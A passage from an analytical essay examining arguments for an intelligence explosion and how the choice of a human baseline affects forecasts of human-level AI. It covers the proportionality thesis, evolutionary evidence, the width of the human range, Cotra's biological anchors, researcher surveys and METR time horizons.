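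Stretching or compressing a scale, however, never changes the order of the things on it. A program that ranks above the world champion in Elo points also does so in odds. Definitions that only require machines to surpass people, such as Chalmers's AI+, therefore don't depend on the units. A scale on which distances mean something is needed only for definitions that require machines to be a certain distance ahead, such as Good's "far surpass", Kurzweil's billionfold expansion and Chalmers's superintelligence, which is as far above the best human as that human is above a mouse. Chalmers concedes that if his argument for an explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one. He restricts it to measures that match people's intuitive sense of how far apart minds are. That is reasonable, but people have few intuitions about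 minds far above the human level.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Suppose a system makes one mistake in ten tasks, then one in a hundred, then one in a thousand. The average time between its mistakes grows tenfold at each step and becomes infinite when it stops making them, while its success rate rises only from 90 percent to 99, then 99.9, and finally 100. Ord thinks that METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes skilled humans) that an AI system completes at a given success rate, behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite time horizon would perform the kinds of tasks in METR's test perfectly, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

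Physics offers a precedent. The equations that Karl Schwarzschild published for a black hole in 1916 contained a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary to which so many writers compare the technological singularity. Physicists needed decades to establish that it was an artefact of the coordinates. (The singularity at the centre of the black hole doesn't go away when the coordinates change.)

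### One crossing or many

Giving the crossing a single date also assumes that intelligence is a single ability, but machines are good at some things and bad at others. Suppose a person scores 100 in each of three abilities, a machine scores 400, 100 and 25, and all the machine's scores double every year. The machine passed the person in its best ability two years ago, is passing her in the second now, and will pass her in its worst in two years. Its average score is 175, so it passed her average about ten months ago. These dates span four years, and more measurement would not determine which one is the real crossing. The span would be wider if the machine's weakest ability improved more slowly than the others, which might happen if it is weak because progress in it is hard.

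Chalmers reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a related worry, that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so centred on people that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. This is a good defence of using human abilities to decide what matters, but it doesn't help determine when machines cross the human level, because people care about many abilities.

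Walsh (2016) complains in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that arguments for a singularity seldom say whether machines must surpass average human intelligence or that of the smartest person who ever lived. He says human intelligence is better described as a probability distribution than as a point. Chalmers is more careful than most, with separate levels for the average and the most intelligent human. His definitions don't date the human baseline, but elsewhere in the 2010 paper he stipulates "current human standards", which fixes the baseline for AI+. He also counts people with brain implants or technologically extended minds as artificial, so a sufficiently able engineer with her software could be AI+.

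If "human level" means today's level, people can surpass it themselves. Robin Hanson raised this objection in a commentary on Chalmers's paper. He argued that rising test scores and cultural development would eventually take humanity as far beyond today's level as Chalmers expects machines to go, so Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting. Chalmers answered that a gain of three IQ points a decade would add only 90 points in 300 years, which he thought might bring people to the level of AI+ but not to superintelligence. Even that estimate is generous, because scores have stopped rising or begun to fall in several countries. Still, crossing today's human level needn't be a turning point, since few would call it a singularity if people did it over three centuries.

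### Designers of designers

The human level looks special because humans are the first creatures known to design things that think. Chimpanzees make tools, but none has made a tool that makes better tools. On this argument, a human-level machine would also be able to design intelligence and, unlike humans, wouldn't have to wait for biological reproduction and evolution to improve itself.

Walsh objects that this assumes its conclusion. People may be intelligent enough to design a calculator, or even a machine that outperforms them, without being intelligent enough to design one that sets off runaway improvement. He also thinks the history of science is a reason to doubt that human intelligence is special. Copernicus moved the earth from the centre of the universe and Darwin put people among the apes, so it would be odd if the spectrum from cockroach to mouse to human had a tipping point exactly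 at the human level. Walsh grants that a tipping point may exist somewhere, and in 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

His suspicion is justified about general intelligence, but an ordinary point on a scale can still be a threshold. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of uranium and graphite bricks. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. With *k* below 1, the reaction levelled off. Each layer raised *k* slightly, and Fermi calculated that it would pass 1 between layers 56 and 57. When the team pulled the control rod out far enough to bring *k* to 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down.

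Layer 57 was made of the same sort of bricks as layer 56. The threshold came from the feedback, not from any special property of the layer. Yudkowsky uses the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence that intelligence behaves like uranium, and he stresses that nobody understands minds well enough to calculate the equivalent of *k*. But it is still a reply to the objection that human intelligence is too ordinary to matter, because a machine whose improvements each lead, on average, to slightly more than one further improvement could be ordinary too.

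By the same reasoning, there are no grounds for putting the threshold at the human level. Yudkowsky thinks Good's ultraintelligent machine would be sufficient to start an explosion but is far more intelligent than necessary. Chalmers says the process could in principle start with a system well below human intelligence overall, provided it could improve itself. He adds that, in practice, people are the clearest example of a system that could start it, and it isn't obvious that anything less intelligent could.

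A machine would also have to improve AI faster than the people already working on it. That could be very hard, since no individual develops AI alone. Yudkowsky argues that it is easier than the size of humanity suggests. Most people aren't scientists, and most scientists don't work on AI. Those who do need sleep, and they lose time to slow communication and long schooling. Given these inefficiencies, he suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match what civilization applies to such a problem. He offers no calculation, and the estimate assumes algorithms of roughly human efficiency, which are a large part of what the project would be trying to find.

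Walsh also objects that being good at a task differs from being good at improving how one learns it, which he considers one of his strongest arguments. By 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognizing speech and objects, but this hadn't helped them improve neural networks, which was still done by people. The distinction still holds, but the example is out of date. Ord lists cases in which AI has found better methods for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way of multiplying matrices (the main calculation in such networks), and written code for new AI systems. People chose the problems in most of these cases, so the cases don't show that a loop of self-improvement can run by itself. But parts of the loop can start while machines are still below people in other respects, which makes a single moment of takeover less likely.

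### The proportionality thesis

Once the process starts, each generation of machines must still improve on the last by a worthwhile amount for an intelligence explosion to follow. This assumes the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers states precisely. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator. The thesis holds that a system more intelligent than its creator by δ can design a system at least δ more intelligent than any that creator could have designed.

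If δ is a gain of 10 percent and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, machines would get there in 49 generations, because 1.1 multiplied by itself 49 times is about 107. Chalmers names three ways in which the thesis could fail:

- Intelligence may have an upper limit.
- Returns may diminish, so that a gain of 10 percent allows only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. In that case, the gains never add up to more than about 21 percent, however many generations follow.
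- More intelligent systems may not be better designers.

His argument requires the thesis to hold for just one type of machine that people can build, and only over a limited number of generations.

After a talk at Berkeley, a teacher offered Chalmers a parody of the intelligence explosion argument. A superteacher is one who surpasses all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would leave current education far behind. This conclusion is clearly false. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the pupils' brains limit how far they can improve. AI designers can build a bigger brain, so they may escape that limit. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, and an argument of that form proves nothing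 until someone shows that the gains carry over from one generation to the next.

Chalmers argues briefly that small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what people design. His example is Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that this example comes from a single moment at the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that gains in design ability will keep pace with gains in intelligence through dozens of later generations of machines. He also objects that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer.

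Both objections succeed. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design skill alone, as Thorstad acknowledges, but Turing's machines couldn't design anything, so the example isn't evidence about whether that skill passes to the next generation. In 2012, Chalmers regretted that none of the commentators on his paper had concentrated on the thesis, which he thought might largely determine the prospects for a singularity.

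Thorstad also gives positive reasons to expect diminishing returns. Like Hanson, he argues that researchers find the easy ideas first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more. Bottlenecks are another reason. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast.

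The argument about easy ideas is relevant to whether the human level is special. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the remaining fish get harder and harder to catch. The difficulty lies in the problems that remain, so it would persist if a machine took over the research. A machine that overtook human researchers in 2035 would start with the problems those researchers had been unable to solve.

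A more intelligent AI might be much better at finding new ideas, but Thorstad's figures on research productivity don't measure how much that would help. They show what happens when a field adds more researchers of the same kind, since the people who searched for drugs in the 2000s had much the same brains as those of the 1950s. Yudkowsky points out that nearly all economic history has the same limitation, because people have reinvested the profits of farming, science and computing in almost everything except bigger brains or faster neurons. The figures are therefore good evidence that AI will get harder to improve, but they are a poor guide to what happens when the systems doing the research also become more intelligent.

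Another of Thorstad's arguments depends on how performance is measured. He cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, including Elo ratings in chess and Go, and infers that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure on which performance grows exponentially, and Ord suggests one, the odds of winning, on which the same gains in chess are exponential. Thorstad could fairly reply that odds of a thousand to one at chess don't make a program a thousand times as intelligent, but the equivalent lead of 1,200 Elo points doesn't measure how much more intelligent it is either.

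Chalmers has a fallback argument in case intelligence has a ceiling close to the human level. A being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, did with hundreds of geniuses over five years would need only more speed and more copies, not better methods of thinking. Chalmers thinks it would still be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. This argument does not support the proportionality thesis, but it gives a different reason why the human level matters: once a machine can do what one person can, its owners can run it faster and copy it.

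### What evolution shows

The evolution of humans from apes is the only known case in which minds themselves improved a great deal. Yudkowsky uses it to argue that returns on better minds don't diminish sharply, at least up to the human level.

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. If every small gain in thinking demanded exponentially more computing power, the step from our ape-like ancestors to people who land on the moon would have required a hundred or a thousand times as much brain. Evolution also didn't slow down. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as getting from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

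The human brain also uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. A mutation might let it do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking had little value, evolution would have favored saving that energy, and brains would have shrunk. Instead, brains grew as they became more efficient, so extra thinking must have been worth still more energy.

Yudkowsky adds a calculation to rule out that each improvement brought only a tiny benefit. A mutation that raises an individual's expected number of descendants by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population of size *N*, and if it spreads, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. With *N* at 10,000 and *s* at 1 percent, the chance is 2 percent and the spread takes about 1,840 generations. With *s* at 0.01 percent, the chance falls to 1 in 5,000 and the time rises to about 184,000 generations, a large part of the few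 hundred thousand that separate people from chimpanzees. If the benefits had shrunk much as brains improved, evolution would nearly have stopped.

This argument concerns benefits to survival and reproduction, which aren't the same as gains in intelligence. A slightly cleverer ape might have had many more children because it outwitted its rivals. An AI that works on the structure of proteins gains no comparable advantage from being slightly better than another AI, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. The evidence also comes from only one lineage and stops at the human level. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, so selection for larger brains had apparently weakened late in human evolution.

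The human record also doesn't clearly show that intelligence alone set people apart from chimpanzees. People are far more numerous, and they can talk. If the main change was that people began to pass on what they learned, it may have been a threshold that a species crosses only once, and machines that learn from human writing already start past it. Yudkowsky replies that humanity may have crossed it only slightly, since people can't transfer a skill from one head to another or make a thousand copies of Einstein, and machines could do the equivalent. He also acknowledges the counterargument that going from no accumulated knowledge to a little might matter more than going from a little to a lot.

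Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives another reason to doubt that AI will leap suddenly at the human level. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an internet forum post, quotes his argument that chimpanzee evolution was "not primarily selecting for making and using technology", or for science or the accumulation of culture. Chimpanzees are bad at these things largely because being good at them did little for a chimpanzee. Once evolution began selecting for these abilities in our ancestors, a few simple changes could bring enormous gains. AI companies, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should pick up the easy gains early.

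A commenter on the post replied that simple changes with large effects obviously existed, or humans wouldn't have evolved, and rightly asked whether AI developers would overlook similar ones. Developers trying hard to make AI useful may still miss an idea for years, and the value of some AI ideas became clear only once computers were fast enough. But such a leap would come when somebody found the idea, which could happen well below human level or well above it.

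Yudkowsky's own defence makes the leap less likely than his conclusion suggests. He accepts that selection for intelligence probably intensified among our ancestors, and argues that the gap between people and chimpanzees could therefore come from a lot of selection with steady returns. If so, nothing unusual happened when our ancestors reached human intelligence, and the evolutionary record wouldn't show a threshold there. It would still show that improvement needn't stall before that level, which counts against the more pessimistic versions of diminishing returns.

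Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects a later form of the analogy, in which evolution built human minds that then learned far faster than evolution could improve them, so training an AI system might produce something inside it that improves far faster than the training does. Pope argues that people learned a great deal in each lifetime, but for most of prehistory nearly all of it was lost when they died, until culture let them pass it on. AI developers already preserve what their systems learn, so they have no comparable gain left to make by doing so. The strength of this argument depends on how much today's systems still forget between tasks.

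### How wide is the human range?

Even if nothing special happens at the human level, how long machines take to pass through it matters. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that people misjudge this because they are used to comparing themselves with each other. The difference between the least and most able person seems huge, but he places the two almost side by side on a scale that also includes mice, chimpanzees and possible superintelligences. A machine could therefore take decades to reach the human range but pass through it very quickly.

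Anatomy supports the view that the range of human intelligence is narrow. All human brains share one basic design, and Yudkowsky notes that the mathematician John von Neumann didn't have a brain twice the average size, though he produced far more than twice as much science as an average person. But that example can also support the opposite view, because the human range is enormous when measured by scientific output. In chess, a beginner and a world champion may be 2,000 Elo points apart, which corresponds to odds of 100,000 to one in the champion's favor. Whether the human range is narrow or wide therefore depends on the units, just as the growth of intelligence does.

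The time between a program first beating a beginner and first beating the champion is the same whatever scale is used to measure ability. The research group AI Impacts has collected such times. Chess programs took roughly half a century to go from beginner level to clearly superhuman play. Go programs took more than 30 years, and programs for the video game *StarCraft* took about 20 years to go from beginner to top professional. In classifying photographs, machines took only about three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

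These historical times depend on both the width of the human range and the speed of progress while machines were inside it. Chess programs entered the range when computers were extremely slow. The comparisons also aren't equally demanding, since a person can learn to label photographs in days but needs many years to become a chess champion. Still, chess programs took half a century to cross the human range, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines always pass through it quickly.

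Two results suggest that machines can take less time to cross the range of human ability. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. The score was one point short of a gold medal, and people first had to translate the problems into a formal language. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think read the new problems in plain English, kept to the students' time limit and scored 35, enough for gold. Five students scored higher, with full marks. Because the contestants are all exceptional, these results cover only the top of the human range, but machines crossed most of that part within a year or so.

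The other case is forecasting world events, where Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which tests people and AI systems on the same questions, reported that the best systems had overtaken the typical member of the public but not superforecasters, people with outstanding records of accurate prediction. A linear projection of the systems' scores reached the superforecasters' level in about November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028. On that estimate, AI would take roughly two years to go from the level of the typical member of the public to that of superforecasters. The estimate assumes that scores on the institute's measure improve linearly, and a different measure could give a different date.

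### How much warning people would get

If machine ability doubles every year and the best person is *w* times as able as an average one, machines go from average to best human ability in log₂(*w*) years. That is one year if *w* is 2, a little over three if *w* is 10, and about ten if *w* is 1,000. If machine ability doubled every four months, these times would be a third as long.

If the range of human intelligence were wide, people would see machines do average work for years before any machine surpassed the best humans. Governments could watch what happened to ordinary workers and prepare. If the range were narrow, the first machine that could replace a mediocre engineer might appear only months before one that could replace the best, and people could infer little from an unimpressive system about how capable its successor would be. Someone who expected a narrow range would have to prepare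 while machines were still clearly below human level, and would risk looking foolish for decades if progress stalled there.

Because machine abilities are uneven, machines overtake people in different fields at different times, and people who lose their lead in one field get some warning about the others. The warning is unreliable because the pace in one field can be a poor guide to the pace in another. Machines took half a century to overtake people at chess but three years at sorting photographs.

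Warning matters most in AI research itself, where a wide human range might give less of it than in chess. A chess program that reaches the level of a club player doesn't speed up the development of better chess programs, but a machine that reaches the level of a competent AI researcher might speed up the development of better AI, since its owners could run thousands of copies. Progress from that level to the level of the best researcher would then take less time than it would at today's pace.

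## How do assumptions about human intelligence change the forecast date?

To forecast when machines will reach the human level, a forecaster needs a figure for that level, and the figure is usually uncertain by a large factor. How much the uncertainty matters depends on how fast machines improve. If machine ability doubles every *d* years, multiplying the human figure by *f* delays the crossing by

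*d* × log₂(*f*) years.

A tenfold higher human baseline delays the forecast date by five years if machine capability doubles every 18 months, but by only 13 months if it doubles every four months. The choice of baseline therefore affects the date less when progress is faster, as long as people don't improve at a similar rate.

Forecasters have compared machines with people by counting the brain's operations, asking experts when machines will outperform human workers, and timing skilled people on tasks. The human benchmark affects the forecast date in all three methods, but the biggest errors and disagreements have come from the assumed rate of progress and the wording of questions.

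### Counting the brain's operations

The roboticist Hans Moravec started making forecasts of this kind in the 1970s. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recounts that his adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec thought the computers were hopelessly slow. By comparing switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits, he estimated that matching the brain would take about a trillion (10¹²) operations per second, a million times what AI researchers' machines could do.

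He later worked from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists knew roughly what it does. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the calculation:

1. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times per second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second.
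3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

An earlier version scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume and gave 10¹³. Moravec's estimate for the brain thus grew a hundredfold between the 1970s and the 1990s.

His dates moved much further than that. In 1974 he thought a programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, costing a few billion dollars, could build a fast enough computer in about ten years. By the late 1990s he expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach the brain's level by about 2030. The cost of transistors was falling a hundredfold per decade, so his higher estimate of the brain's computing power accounts for only about ten years of this delay. Most of the rest comes from the smaller budget. A few billion dollars is about three million times $1,000, and at the same rate prices take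 32 years to fall by that factor.

The hardware forecasts were good. In the 1980s Moravec expected a $10,000 computer to perform 10¹³ operations per second by 2020 or 2030, and by 2020 a graphics processor at about that price could perform 10¹⁴. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) also argued that AI tends to improve as quickly as researchers get faster hardware. But in 2020 there was no human-level AI to run on that processor.

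Kurzweil's two estimates of the brain's computing power differ because they depend on what a machine has to reproduce. In 1999 he multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he gave 10¹⁹ as an upper limit for simulating a particular person's brain closely enough to preserve their personality. The second figure is 500 times the first, so if computers double in power every year, they would reach it about nine years later. A machine might be able to do everything a person can do without copying a particular person's brain, so it may not need the higher figure.

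The most careful estimate is in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He measures computing speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs per second. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. A typical neuron probably fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to match the brain.

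Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10²¹. As a check, Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, scales up from programs that recognize images to the whole brain and gets between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, though he calls two of the inputs "very made-up". Another check uses the brain's power consumption, which is about 20 watts. An idealised computer with that much power could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ standard operations per second. This isn't a strict limit, because the brain may not work by anything like standard operations.

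Differences between people hardly affect Carlsmith's estimate. He estimates the computing power needed to match a "generic human brain" and assumes that the figure is roughly the same for other brains. Normal brains differ in size by up to a factor of two, which is one doubling of computing power, while his main range covers more than thirteen doublings. He also counts only the brain's contribution to a task, leaving out any information processing outside the head. Giving an engineer a library and an AI assistant therefore wouldn't change the estimate, because she would still have the same number of synapses.

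But the range can't explain why human-level AI didn't exist in 2020. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about a billion dollars, already performed 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than the top of the range. Carlsmith emphasises the explanation that a computer fast enough to run a system may be far too slow to train it. One image-recognition network needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many.

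### From running a brain to training one

Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, based her 2020 forecast on what it would take to train a "transformative model". A model is transformative if many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation developers would need to train one with the methods of 2020, and then when they would be able to afford it. She released the forecast as a draft and warned that the numbers were still in flux. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published a summary of her method in 2022.

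This threshold is defined without reference to human ability, but the forecast uses humans as evidence of how much training general intelligence requires. There are several ways to count the training that produced a human mind. Cotra called these counts biological anchors.

| Anchor | Biological quantity | Median training computation, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
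| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's speed, and as many adjustable numbers in the model as there are bytes in human DNA | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
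| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The feedback times simplify what Cotra called the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model makes it better or worse. She assigned the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that all the anchors are far too low.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor the least weight, although it looks the most natural. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 10²⁴ by age 32. Google's language model PaLM had used more than that in training by 2022 and didn't transform the world. Cotra's median for this anchor is 10,000 times the brain's total, partly because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. The total also leaves out the work of everyone who discovered what a 32-year-old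 has learned, and Chollet would consider that work most of what made her intelligent.

Cotra combined the anchors with expected growth in spending, chips and training methods and got a 47 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050, which she rounded to a median of 2050. She soon thought this was too late, and in 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post from February 2026, traces the error mainly to Cotra's estimate of how quickly better training methods would improve efficiency. She expected about 30 percent a year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent. She was nearly right about spending and the price of chips. Her figures implied that developers' effective computation, which is the amount they can afford adjusted for how efficiently they use it, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

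Cotra admitted she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimize for something nobody has built. But matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research found that methods improve much more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious gains, than on hard ones.

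The growth rate affected the forecast date much more than the assumption about the brain did. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Reaching the medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ would take about 21 years, until 2041, if computation grew 3.6-fold a year, but only 11 years if it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra's own date was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow down. If the brain were ten times as fast as she assumed, a model to match it would be ten times as large and need more data, so training might take up to a hundred times as much computation. A hundredfold increase would add 3.6 years at the slower growth rate and less than two at the faster one.

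At the faster rate, choosing between one lifetime and all of evolution moves the date by only 13 years, even though the two differ by a factor of ten trillion.

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model in 2023 to include AI speeding up its own development, and got a median of 2043. When a later analyst reran his version with Epoch AI's measured growth rates, the date became 2030. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that the anchors were roughly right, since 2030 agrees with current expectations. But those expectations are also forecasts, and the anchors can't be properly tested until someone trains a transformative model and others can see how much computation it took.

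Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, partly because he expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant before 2050. No such break with existing methods had come by early 2026, according to the blog, though he was right to expect earlier dates. The blogger Nostalgebraist made the more useful criticism that a complicated model can depend almost entirely on one or two guesses, such as the one about training methods.

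### Whom machines have to beat in a survey

Surveys ask people for a date instead of deriving one from the brain, so the human baseline depends on how the question describes it. AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 of them from 2023. The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence, which exists once "unaided machines" can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

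"Unaided" describes the machines, which have to work without human help. The definition doesn't specify whether the workers may use AI. Real workers do, so one respondent could reasonably picture an accountant with an AI assistant while another pictures her with only a spreadsheet.

Researchers' median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial newspaper Portfolio. AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026, but the 1,580 respondents had answered in December 2024. Only about 10 percent of the people invited took part, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at conferences.

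The same survey asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the median answer was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 56 years later. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of separate puzzles, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons and plumbers. The gap can't come from a stricter human baseline, and it is a reason not to treat either date as the researchers' settled opinion.

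Other forecasters use different thresholds. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The Forecasting Research Institute sets a much higher threshold, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

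Those two dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the experts gave a median probability of 80 percent. Someone who gave both median answers would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 percent, or 40 percent, and her unconditional median would be later than 2050. Comparing the institute's 2050 directly with AI Impacts' 2042 makes the two groups look closer than they are. The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

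Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, uses lists of tests instead of the human level. A "weakly general" AI has to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation. It also has to resolve ambiguous pronouns, explore every room in an old video game, and reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of an SAT, an American university entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020. For the site's "first general AI system", the Turing test lasts two hours, with judges trying to expose the machine. That system must also answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, and assemble a model car from instructions. In July 2026, the median forecasts were August 2028 for the weaker list and October 2032 for the stronger one.

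| Source and time of the answers | Human bar | Median date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | A typical human, in most professions | 2040–2050 | Undisrupted science |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Human workers, at every task and at lower cost | 2042 | Undisrupted science, as in the 2023 round |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Human workers, in every occupation and at lower cost | 2098 | Undisrupted science, as in the 2023 round |
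| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | A 90th-percentile professional, in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI, July 2026 | Fixed tests, including an SAT from about 2015–2020 | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, first general AI system, July 2026 | Harder fixed tests, including a robotic one | October 2032 | None |

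These groups differ in who answered and when, so the bar explains only part of the spread in dates. The two Metaculus questions come closest to isolating the bar's effect, because forecasters on the same website answered both at the same time, about 1,800 for the weaker list of tests and 1,900 for the stronger. The forecast date for the stronger list is four years later.

A survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews shows how much a lower bar can matter. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (October 2026) reports that 22.3 percent of them said AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person already exists. Only 5.9 percent said the same of AI far better than the best experts. The sample is small. A researcher could, without contradiction, say that the first kind of AI already exists and give 2050 for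 the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI.

Requiring machines to overtake people in every occupation probably delays the institute's date more than the 90th-percentile threshold does, because a single remaining occupation is enough to postpone it.

None of these thresholds specifies that the people may have enhanced brains, and most leave open whether they may use AI. A percentile threshold changes with the profession. If all professionals adopt AI, the 90th-percentile professional is someone who uses AI unusually well, unless the forecaster excludes such help. The SAT requirement avoids this ambiguity because it uses scores from 2015 to 2020, which stay the same even if students in 2030 have better tools. Metaculus therefore comes closest to a fixed baseline, but it tests things that few people would call the essence of human intelligence.

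### Hours of skilled work

Since 2025 many forecasters have relied on METR's time horizon, which rates AI systems by how long their tasks take people. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in programming, machine learning and computer security. It then has an AI system attempt each task several times and fits a curve relating its success rate to the human completion time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve falls to 50 percent. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, and the system may finish them in minutes.

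The people METR timed were professionals in those fields, with about five years of experience on average, and they worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents. The original times date from before March 2025, when METR introduced the measure, so nobody could have had help from a later AI system. These times are therefore close to a fixed baseline, though METR has since added tasks.

The testers were newcomers to the code they worked on. When METR compared contractors with the people who maintained one of its own software projects, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. Both groups were skilled humans without special tools, and they differed only in how well they knew the code. An AI that matches a contractor on a nine-hour task may therefore be doing work that a maintainer would finish in 30 minutes to two hours. If time horizons double every four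 months, using maintainers as the standard would delay the date at which AI reaches any given threshold by 9 to 17 months.

Recent time horizon estimates have become very uncertain because the best systems can do nearly all the tasks. Cotra, who now works at METR, describes the problem in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. In January 2026 she predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 of the software tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. For many of the long tasks, METR had estimated the human time instead of measuring it. In May 2026 METR called all measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its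 current tasks.

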